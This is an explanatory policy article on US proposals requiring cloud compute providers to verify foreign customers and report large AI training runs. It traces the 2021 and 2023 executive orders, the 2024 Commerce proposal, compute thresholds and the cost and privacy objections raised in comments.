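# The debate over US know-your-customer rules for cloud compute providers

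## Where the idea came from, 2021 to 2023

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trains a large AI model. The method came from banking, where "know-your-customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their clients are before and while serving them. The proposal carried out a 2021 order by Donald Trump, which called for identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers, and a 2023 order by Joe Biden, which added the reports on AI. Researchers who study how governments might oversee AI through "compute", the chips and processing power that AI needs, supported this kind of oversight. Cloud companies and privacy advocates objected to the rule's scope, its cost and the personal data it would gather.

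### Rented servers and the trouble with tracing them

The business at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure owns the hardware and rents out processing, storage or networking, while the customer chooses the software to run on it. Some customers rent a whole physical machine. Others rent a "virtual private server", one of several simulated computers that share a machine. Opening an account takes little. Providers told Commerce in 2021 that they had no uniform set of data they collected from new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the text of the later proposal. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce agency that runs US export controls.)

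Laws against money laundering require banks to verify who their clients are. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2021), a technology-policy think tank, traced the idea of identity checks for cloud customers to those laws.

The SolarWinds hack gave the US a reason to extend know-your-customer rules to cloud providers. In 2020 hackers, probably from Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malware in a software update that the Texas company SolarWinds then sent to 18,000 organisations, including nine US government agencies. The hackers had rented a server from GoDaddy, an American hosting company, as Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), explained in NPR's *After a major hack, U.S. looks to fix a cyber 'blind spot'* (2021). Anyone watching a victim's network saw one American computer communicating with another. Microsoft said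 the Chinese group that first exploited flaws in its Exchange email software also leased virtual private servers in US data centres, according to Breaking Defense's *Nakasone Warns Adversaries Hack Unseen in US* (2021).

The law then slows investigators. The NSA collects intelligence abroad and is not allowed to follow suspicious traffic once it enters the country. It can alert the FBI, but the FBI has to seek a court's permission and consult the company that may be the target, which probably takes days. General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, told senators in March 2021 that adversaries could set up, do their work and take everything down "before a warrant can be issued", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*. By then the attacker may have wiped the server and rented another. Some attackers buy through a foreign reseller, a non-US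 person who holds an account with an American provider to resell its services. The reseller may not have recorded the buyer's identity.

KYC rules are meant to ensure that providers can give investigators a verified name, payment records and connection logs once they have a warrant, though the rules would not speed up the warrant itself. They are also meant to make it harder for an attacker who has lost one server to rent another.

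### The 2021 order and its critics

Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (White House, 2021) on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, said that abuse of American infrastructure as a service (IaaS) had "played a role in every cyber incident during the last four years". O'Brien (2021) supported this very broad claim with only two cases, SolarWinds and the security firm FireEye, both breached by the same hackers.

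The order gave the commerce secretary 180 days to propose rules under which US providers would verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would have to keep:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each occasion.

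The secretary could exempt a provider, or a type of account, that followed good security practice. The order also created two "special measures". The first let the secretary ban or restrict accounts for people in a foreign jurisdiction where significant numbers of people were obtaining or reselling American IaaS for malicious purposes. The second let the secretary do the same to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. The order's definition of IaaS covered even free trials, but its text did not mention AI.

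The 180 days ran out in July 2021 without a proposed rule. On 24 September, the U.S. Department of Commerce issued a request for comments, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). Several of its 15 questions addressed weak points of the plan. Commerce asked whether a provider could check foreigners without checking everyone. It also asked whether the rules should put more weight on watching accounts over time than on sign-up, since attackers often have fake names and documents, and what it could learn from the due-diligence rules for banks. The request again did not mention AI.

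The department received 21 replies. It reported that commenters generally supported identity checks and that many wanted them to cover a wide range of products, though most also warned of the burden. The industry letters were less supportive than that summary suggests. ITIF agreed with the aim but wanted the order rescinded. Its objection that was hardest to answer was that providers would have to make Americans prove they are American, because a foreigner could otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, had taken steps to look American.

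Critics also questioned whether the checks would catch serious attackers. ITIF expected such attackers to use stolen payment details or shell companies, or to buy accounts that somebody else had already verified. *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse* (Friedman, 2021) reported that BSA, the software industry's trade association, similarly argued that attackers who can launch operations from American servers, many of them backed by governments, can also get around a data-collection rule.

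The International Center for Law & Economics gave the best answer to this in its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*. It argued that providers profit from easy anonymous sign-up but do not bear all the harm it does to society, so the market will not fix the problem by itself. In its view, the rules should aim to give courts and police the information they need in most cases, and need not stop every spy. It counted the effect on Americans caught up in the checks as a drawback, but not a decisive one. The center still wanted minimal requirements that did not prescribe a particular technology. It and BSA disagreed little about the facts. Both expected the most capable attackers to evade the rules, but they differed over whether catching the rest justified the burden.

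Some objections were commercial. ITIF feared that hackers might target providers to steal scans of customers' identity documents, that checking documents by hand in multiple languages could delay new accounts, and that law-abiding foreigners might take their business to non-American clouds. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Voci (2021) supported the order's goal but warned that it would hurt American providers in Europe and disrupt talks with the European Union over data transfers. Many commenters hoped that providers with good security practices would be exempt from the rules, while others thought any exemption would defeat the rules' purpose.

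Commerce did not publish a proposal for more than two years after this, but the plan continued as a cybersecurity measure. In December 2022 the White House asked its telecommunications advisory committee, NSTAC, what companies were already doing voluntarily about foreign abuse of American infrastructure. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023) covers this subject. The White House released its *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) in July. Under initiative 2.4.1, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, Commerce was to publish a proposed rule for IaaS providers and resellers.

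### Egan and Heim's case for watching compute

By then another group had become interested in who rents American computers, for a different reason. In October 2022 the US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres and use them over the internet. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed using KYC to address this gap. Their concern went beyond China. They wanted the government to know who was building "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because they feared these models might help people make biological weapons or carry out automated cyberattacks.

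Why watch compute, of all the things that go into an AI model? Their answer is that it is scarce, expensive and easy to count. The compute used in a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most developers could not afford to build data centres for it and rented from a few large companies. Those companies bill by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can turn chip-hours into floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps whose total measures the size of a training run:

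total FLOP ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip

For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 1,000 hours (3.6 million seconds). This is an upper bound, because real chips run below full speed. The provider can calculate it from its own invoices without looking at the customer's code or data.

Egan and Heim preferred controlling digital access to relying only on limits on chip sales, because the US government cannot recall an exported chip or control what it computes, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large machine. A cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and can cut a customer off. For the same reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud use, which a bill in Congress had proposed that July. They thought a ban would reduce American firms' market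 share and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere. They did want to require a licence for any use of compute above a set threshold by anyone on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

#### What banking taught them

US banks must identify their customers, assess the risk they pose, examine risky ones more closely, keep monitoring them, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. They must also identify a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who substantially control it or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. Egan and Heim took these rules as their model but acknowledged their problems. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and banks largely ignored it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.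 People who knew that banks reported transactions above $10,000 a day split their money into smaller sums, a practice known as "structuring".

The model is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They still expected the burden on cloud companies to be low, because the full checks would apply to very few customers. That reasoning holds for a scheme with a high threshold, but not for the 2021 order, which had no threshold.

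#### The four steps

Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have qualified. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly because it could become too high or too low. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but it could be raised if society learned to manage the risks. Providers would set warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and complete the checks before a customer crossed it. A customer who reached it unchecked would lose access.

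For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the birth date, nationality, home address and identification number of each beneficial owner, then check these against government registries. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for, look into anyone the customer was subletting it to, and then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose. It would also keep records of the customers it had served and refused.

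Providers would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. The suggested signs included being on a US sanctions or export list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding sources, and requesting far more compute than the leading models had needed. The last sign would help detect an unexpected leap in AI development by anyone, hostile or not.

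Egan and Heim wanted the government to have its own expertise because they worried that the companies would know far more than their regulator and might end up steering it. They proposed a new Commerce Department unit to write and enforce the rules, with help from BIS, the Treasury's financial-crime agency and outside experts. They also wanted real penalties, a power to order a provider to stop serving a customer, and possibly rewards for whistleblowers.

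If only the US imposed checks, customers who valued privacy could move to countries with looser rules, and the US would lose influence as it lost market share. Egan and Heim recommended seeking agreement first with allies that have many data centres (they estimated that Europe had about a quarter of the world's) and eventually setting up an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards. As a last resort, the US could withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate.

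#### Who would be covered, and what would get past

The 2021 order covered every foreign customer of every US provider, however small, whereas Egan and Heim proposed full checks only for customers above the threshold, whether foreign or American. They named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as examples of affected providers, and left open whether a technology company that trains models on its own chips should keep the same records. They suggested combining the two schemes in tiers, with light identity checks for all IaaS under the 2021 order and thorough checks at the frontier. Covering companies that use their own hardware would probably require a new executive order.

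They conceded that the scheme had several limits. It would miss some specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons but need little compute. A provider can ask what a customer is doing but cannot easily confirm the answer, because privacy terms, and sometimes the hardware, prevent it from looking. Training a model and running a finished one both use a lot of chips, and telling them apart from the outside was still a research problem. Rented compute may also overstate the size of the final training run, because trial runs and revisions can bring a developer's total to two to four times as much.

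Structuring is the most serious of these problems. A developer could divide a project among several providers so that each sees a customer below the threshold. To catch this, competing providers would have to share information about their clients, which antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim were somewhat reassured that frontier developers want thousands of chips wired closely together and that orders of that size go through a sales team. They also expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, but they offered no usage data to test this forecast about a market with a handful of frontier developers.

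### What Biden's order added

On 30 October 2023, the same month as the paper, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Trump later revoked. The order resembles Egan and Heim's scheme, but this does not show that they prompted it. Since at least July, Commerce had been due to write an identity rule that covered resellers, and Microsoft had publicly proposed KYC for AI in May.

The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave Commerce 90 days to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to report any foreign person who dealt with them to train a large AI model with capabilities that could be useful in malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to include at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce would decide which models counted, and a compute threshold in the order would apply until it did. Providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers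 unless the resellers reported such training runs by their own customers. The order also gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign account holders. This closed a gap in the 2021 scheme, which had let attackers buy from a careless reseller without dealing with the American provider.

Legally, the new duties were still about hacking. Biden's letter to Congress, in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presented them as further steps under the same national emergency over cyberattacks that Trump had relied on in 2021. That explains why the clauses on cloud providers cover only AI models useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity", and why providers had to report only on foreigners. Biological weapons, which also worried Egan and Heim,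 come up in other parts of the order. A separate part required American developers of the most powerful models to report to the government themselves.

The 90 days ended on Sunday 28 January 2024, and Commerce's proposal appeared in the Federal Register the next morning.

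## What the January 2024 proposal would have required

The document consisted of a preamble, in which Commerce explained its plan and asked for comments, and the draft regulation itself. The two disagree in several places. Only the draft regulation could have become law, so its wording matters more, but the preamble is a guide to what Commerce intended. The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Commerce expected companies to comply within a year of any final rule.

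### Who and what the rule covered

The duties would have applied to any "US person" offering IaaS. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the country. American resellers would have counted as providers, though they could have adopted their supplier's identity programme by agreement. Commerce would have regulated foreign resellers only through their American suppliers, which would have had to enforce the rules and drop resellers that did not comply.

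The proposed rule would not have covered foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters had argued in 2021 that covering them would go beyond Trump's order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed. A subsidiary that held an account with its parent and resold the service might still have counted as a foreign reseller, but the draft did not address that case. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure includes only the main direct providers, while the upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud services.

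The definition of IaaS came from Trump's order, free trials included, and set no minimum size or spend. Commerce also meant it to include:

- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website close to its visitors
- proxy services, which relay a user's traffic through another computer
- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a server.

These additions fit the definition awkwardly, because it describes products on which customers can run software they choose, and customers of a name-resolution service do not normally do that. The rule did not cover domain name registration, because a registrar supplies no computing resource.

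### One customer's path through the checks

A hypothetical animation studio in São Paulo wants to rent servers from a Brazilian reseller of an American cloud. Two founders own 40 percent each, an aunt owns the other 20 percent, and a hired chief executive runs the business. The founders would be beneficial owners because each holds at least 25 percent, while the aunt would not because she holds less. The chief executive would probably also be one because of "substantial control", a term Commerce asked the public to help define.

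The reseller would need a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), the set of procedures at the centre of the proposal. Before opening the account it would have to collect the address, payment and contact details that the 2021 order had listed, along with:

- every name the studio trades under
- the country under whose law it exists
- the places from which it will use the servers
- the names of its beneficial owners.

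The reseller would collect the same kind of identifying information about the beneficial owners and log each later visit to the account. Commerce dropped national identification numbers from the 2021 list because it concluded from public comments that checking them was unnecessary and would be a heavy burden.

Next the reseller would verify the information it had collected, using documents, other methods or both. Commerce did not prescribe which documents to use. Each company would choose methods that suited its products, customers and risks, as long as they let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If the first checks left doubts about the studio's identity, the reseller would have to find out more about the individuals behind it, including those who sign on its behalf.

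The CIP would have to specify in advance what happens if one founder's papers do not match: when the reseller should refuse the account, on what terms the studio could use it while checks continued (such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring), and when to close it. It would also need a remedy for honest customers who fail the check or are victims of identity theft. The draft was inconsistent about timing. It required verification before an account opened but also provided for customers to use accounts during verification, and in the preamble Commerce asked whether to allow early access at all.

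The reseller would have to keep the records, including a copy or description of any document it relied on, for at least two years after the account closed or the studio last used it. Only staff who needed the records could see them. The studio would have to report any new beneficial owner, and the reseller would also have to recheck the studio's information from time to time.

The reseller would have kept the studio's details and would not normally have sent them to Commerce, though an investigator with legal authority could have obtained them. The American provider would have sent Commerce an annual certification covering its own CIP and that of each foreign reseller. The provider would have had to report the methods of verification, the tools for detecting malicious activity and AI training, the number of customers and a list of foreign resellers. It would also have had to report the number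 of accounts held by unverified foreign customers, with each account's start date and planned shutdown date. Commerce could have demanded any reseller's written CIP within ten calendar days, assessed a provider's compliance and requested an audit.

According to the preamble, the provider would have had to end its relationship with the Brazilian reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was neglecting its CIP or making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse. The draft regulation was more lenient. It would have required the provider to take steps towards closing the reseller's account, but the 30-day limit applied only once the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship would raise the risk of malicious use. This would have given a reseller some time to fix the problem, though the draft did not specify how much.

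### Sorting every customer, verifying the foreign ones

The studio is plainly foreign, but a provider would also have had to determine whether every other applicant was foreign, including Americans, because the rule would have exempted a customer only if it and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A Delaware company half owned by a French founder living in Paris would still have been covered.

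Commerce intended providers to collect enough information to decide which customers were American, and to verify the identities of only the foreign people and companies. In the preamble, it wrote that providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers. But the draft regulation required that data only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and left each provider to decide what to ask everyone else.

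In practice the two tasks differed little. Providers would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" to find out the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American, and one clause exempted an American's account only after the provider had verified the person's status through the same procedures it used for foreigners. These clauses addressed ITIF's 2021 objection that foreigners could claim to be American, but Commerce did not specify how thoroughly providers should check such claims. It asked for comments on whether the proposed data would let providers distinguish Americans from foreigners, and on whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who proved to be American.

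### The way out for well-defended providers

A provider could avoid the identity programme by running what the Bureau of Industry and Security called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would have to list the "red flags" relevant to its business, meaning patterns or activities that suggest malicious use, such as suspicious identity papers, odd behaviour on an account or a warning from the police. It would also have to detect these red flags, respond to them (by contacting the customer, for example, or suspending the account) and keep the list up to date. The board or a senior manager would have to approve and oversee the programme.

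The commerce secretary would decide on each application for an exemption after consulting the defence and homeland security secretaries, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. Voluntary help with police investigations would count in a provider's favour, as would membership of a consortium in which companies share warning signs in ways that protect customers' privacy. The secretary could also exempt particular foreign resellers or types of account. Exempt providers would report to Commerce every year, and the secretary could withdraw an exemption at any time.

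A provider that monitors account activity may catch an attacker whose fake documents would have passed an identity check. But the police would have less information, because an exempt provider would not have to hold verified customer names. The proposal also gave companies no firm standard for predicting whether their programme would qualify for the exemption.

### Restrictions and penalties

The proposal also set out how the secretary would use the two "special measures" in Trump's order, the powers to restrict accounts by country or by person. Commerce could open an investigation itself or act on a referral from another agency or a provider. For a country, the secretary would consider how much malicious activity came from it, whether attackers had obtained American services there, and whether it had a treaty with the US on sharing evidence. For a person, the secretary would also weigh their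 legitimate business and whether a milder step would be enough. Before choosing either measure, the secretary would have to consider the harm to American providers and to lawful trade. A measure would last up to 365 days, and the secretary could renew it.

According to the preamble, a measure would have taken effect 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation would not have required providers to act until 180 days after the secretary's decision. Six months' public notice would make a measure nearly useless against a hacker who can replace a server in a day, though it could still work against a reseller whose business depends on a steady supply from American providers.

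Violations included failing to maintain a CIP, missing a certification and making a false statement to Commerce. The penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A provider that failed to report a $50 million training contract could have faced a penalty of $100 million. Wilful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

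### The report on AI training

By contrast, the duties that came from Biden's 2023 order would have required providers to give Commerce the customer's name. A provider would have had to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with possible uses in malicious cyber activity. No exemption covered this duty, so even a provider with an approved deterrence programme would have had to file.

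Commerce took its definition of "knowledge" from its export-control rules. The definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, which an official can infer from a company's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts. A provider therefore could not protect itself by declining to ask what a customer wanted a large number of chips for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples of reportable deals. The simplest is a foreign company that signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American cloud. Another is an American company that invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of cloud credits, with reason to believe the recipient will use them to train such a model. A deal could also become reportable midway, if changes to the training or new findings about the model showed that it would qualify. In the last example, an American company trains a model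 for a foreign client on computers it keeps in someone else's building, and the American company has to report the deal.

#### Which models counted

To be covered, a model had to be able to help with or automate some part of an attack, such as finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up passwords, or spreading disinformation. It also had to have either the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is roughly a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks.

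A cloud provider cannot apply that test to a model that does not exist yet. A further sentence offered a workable test, under which a model counted if it met technical conditions that Commerce would publish later, in notices interpreting the rule, and revise as the technology changed. Commerce said these conditions might include an amount of compute but gave no figure. Companies were therefore commenting on a reporting duty without knowing which models it would cover.

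#### What the report contained, and when it was due

The report would have included the same details about the customer as the identity programme, along with the place from which the training request came. It would also have covered the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- how the customer protected the trained model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to copy it
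- any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed model weights or source code.

In the preamble, Commerce described a much narrower requirement, covering only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. The difference matters to a provider because it can estimate the number of operations from its own invoices but would have to ask the customer about past breaches.

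Under the proposal, a provider had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which then had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Corrections and answers to follow-up questions were also due within 15 days. If a reseller still did not comply after a warning, the supplier had to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances.

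Commerce would have learned from the report that a foreign company was training a powerful model, and could have asked about risks to national security. This part of the rule would not have required the customer to wait for permission to train the model.

### How large a model had to be

Biden's order supplied a temporary test until Commerce set its own. As printed in the Federal Register, it had two conditions, and a model had to meet both:

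1. Training requires more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
2. Training takes place on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The order set stricter rules for developers in the US than for foreign cloud customers. US developers had to report any model above 10^26 operations, whatever hardware it ran on, and anyone who owned a cluster of the specified size had to report that separately. For models trained mainly on biological data, the reporting threshold was much lower, at 10^23 operations. The test for foreign cloud customers had no lower threshold for such models.

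Some arithmetic shows what the two conditions mean together. Assume that an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second at most, and that a real training run achieves 40 percent of that. Then:

time to reach 10^26 = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds

For 100,000 chips this gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| H100 chips in one data centre | Theoretical maximum per second | Time to reach 10^26 | Meets both conditions? |
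|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | about 29 days | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | about 58 days | No |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | about 290 days | No |

The second condition thus exempted developers willing to train slowly. A developer with 10,000 chips could spend most of a year training a model as large as the one in the first row without triggering a report. So could a developer able to split the work between two data centres with 50,000 chips each. The fastest runs would trigger a report, but if the customer in the first row bought through a foreign reseller and began training at once, the run could end a day before the report was due at Commerce.

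The order also left the cluster condition open to interpretation because it did not specify the precision of the operations. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would be enough if 8-bit operations were counted.

#### How many models are above the line

When Commerce published its proposal, no known model had reached 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above the threshold. By then the temporary test had lapsed because Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January (Trump administration notice, 2025).

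Models have become harder to count because many developers do not disclose how much compute they use. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations and put two of them above 10^26 (Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI has since named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. At least three models are therefore above 10^26, and the real number is probably much higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 12 to 38. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Two to three dozen is a reasonable estimate for December 2026.

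All three known models come from American companies, which would not have been foreign customers under the rule. The largest estimate for a foreign developer's model in the mid-2025 list was 3.6 × 10^25, for China's GLM-4-Plus, about a third of the threshold. The temporary test would therefore not have produced a report on any foreign developer's model with a public estimate through mid-2025.

The 10^26 figure was meant to be provisional, but it has remained in use after the order ended. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, note that California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act both use it. They consider it a poor measure of danger, partly because of gains in training efficiency, which Egan and Heim had also pointed to. One source of those gains is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. New York's legislators accounted for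 this by also covering models distilled from those above the threshold, whereas Biden's test for foreign cloud customers considered only the number of operations and cluster size.

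## The arguments for and against the proposal in 2024

Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that Commerce received nearly 500 comments. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, data centres and domain registrars, filed 39 pages asking Commerce to withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would reach far more companies and cost far more than Commerce realised, and that nobody had shown that identity checks reduce hacking. BSA (2024), the software industry's association, was milder, writing that know-your-customer rules could help the government oversee AI if they concentrated on the most capable models.

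Heim and Egan (2023) made the best case for such rules in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment on Commerce's export controls for AI chips submitted six weeks before the proposal appeared. Allison and Triolo (2024) set out the government's reasoning in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, published the day comments closed. In their account, the rule was meant to stop hackers, close the gap in the chip export controls and monitor frontier AI. Combining these three purposes in one rule caused much of the trouble.

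### What the checks would cost

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the number of firms (25 to 1,837) and the number of new accounts each would have to check in a year. Commerce assumed 100 to 1,000 accounts but, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out, gave no support for the figure. It estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. That comes to 2,500 checks for about $100,000 at the low end, and 1.8 million checks for about $72 million at the high end.

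An upper limit of 1,000 accounts is hard to believe for a large provider. If one company opened a million foreign accounts a year, spending 20 minutes on each would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 160 full-time staff. At the rate Commerce used, that would cost the company $39 million, and five such companies would together spend more than the highest estimate for the whole industry.

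The coalition's counter-estimates have problems too. It cited nearly 200 million live websites and billions of users of virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's location and encrypt traffic). Those are worldwide totals accumulated over years, so they are poor estimates of how many foreigners open an account with an American company in one year. It also cited a 2022 survey in which each customer review cost banks $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Those reviews are very different from checking a new customer who wants to rent a small server.

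Its most damaging figure was one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build an identity programme, because sign-up systems designed to take payments cannot check passports. At $1 million each, set-up alone for 172 firms would use up Commerce's highest cost estimate. The member had an interest in giving a high figure, but Commerce's estimate of 330 hours a year per provider would cover about 1,000 checks of 20 minutes each, leaving almost no time to build the system.

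The number of firms the rule would cover depended on its definition of IaaS. The coalition feared that the phrase "software that is not predefined" could cover a blogging platform or a folder of family photos in the cloud, and it noted that the census category closest to the definition contains more than 17,000 firms. Commerce could have fixed much of this by redrafting the definition. BSA asked the department to explicitly exclude ready-made software and platforms. The coalition wanted the rule to cover only software that can harm other systems and that the customer fully controls.

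### Passports, logs and privacy law

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a digital-rights group that supported the proposal's aim, examined how Americans would prove they were not foreign. A driving licence would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one, so they would need a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Providers facing audits and fines would tend to keep copies of these documents, including those of journalists and dissidents. CDT asked Commerce to specify what evidence was acceptable and to make providers destroy it promptly once they had confirmed that a customer was American. Commerce had already asked about deletion, so it could easily have accepted this request, but Americans would still have lost the ability to rent a server anonymously.

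Foreign customers faced a greater loss of privacy, because providers would keep their details and login records for two years after the account closed. CDT thought this disproportionate for a rule that covered every foreign customer regardless of risk. It also saw a conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. CDT shared ITIF's earlier worry that hackers would target the stored records. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days, which would protect customers but hinder investigators. If a victim discovered a break-in six months after the hacker abandoned the server, the provider would already have deleted the records.

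The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was most concerned about people living under repressive governments, who use VPNs and similar services to avoid surveillance. Nearly all of them are foreigners, so the checks would apply to them in full if Commerce treated VPNs as IaaS, as its mention of proxy services suggested it would. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) added that some governments might demand the data from resellers, or copy the rule to identify their critics. Excluding VPNs and proxies from the rule would address much of this objection, but it would also exempt services that hackers use.

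### Would the checks stop anyone?

Critics relied heavily on the 2023 report by NSTAC, whose members are industry executives. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the report's conclusion that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. Critics repeated the 2021 warnings about stolen identities and added that hackers could take over a legitimate customer's account or move to an uncooperative provider abroad. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, noted that attackers also use prepaid cards and internet phone numbers. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid behind hijacked routers and security cameras instead of opening accounts that would be subject to identity checks.

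This was expert judgment from people whose companies would have to pay for the checks. NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of how to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones. Commerce had no better evidence. The coalition was right to complain that, three years after Trump's order, there were still no reliable figures on which kinds of cloud service hackers abused or how much harm this caused.

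Several of the objections were weaker than the critics thought. NSTAC warned that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet hackers' demand. If so, hackers would have to buy a stolen identity to get what previously took only an email address and a payment method, although the people whose identities were stolen would also be harmed. The coalition argued that a criminal could instead buy a used laptop and connect to open Wi-Fi. But a laptop in Moscow does not give a hacker an American internet address, which was the attraction of American servers. Moving to a foreign host has the same drawback, and it also moves the traffic abroad, where the NSA may lawfully monitor it.

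A false identity can also help investigators. The hacker still has to pay and log in from somewhere, and a reused card number or address can link one account to another. But providers already hold some of this information, so the rule would help only through whatever it added, which no one had measured.

### The industry's alternative

Industry groups preferred the exemption for companies that run a programme to detect and deter abuse. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which eleven associations signed, asked Commerce to emphasise these programmes over identity checks. The signatories said many of their members already analysed customers' behaviour for signs of abuse and acted on what they found.

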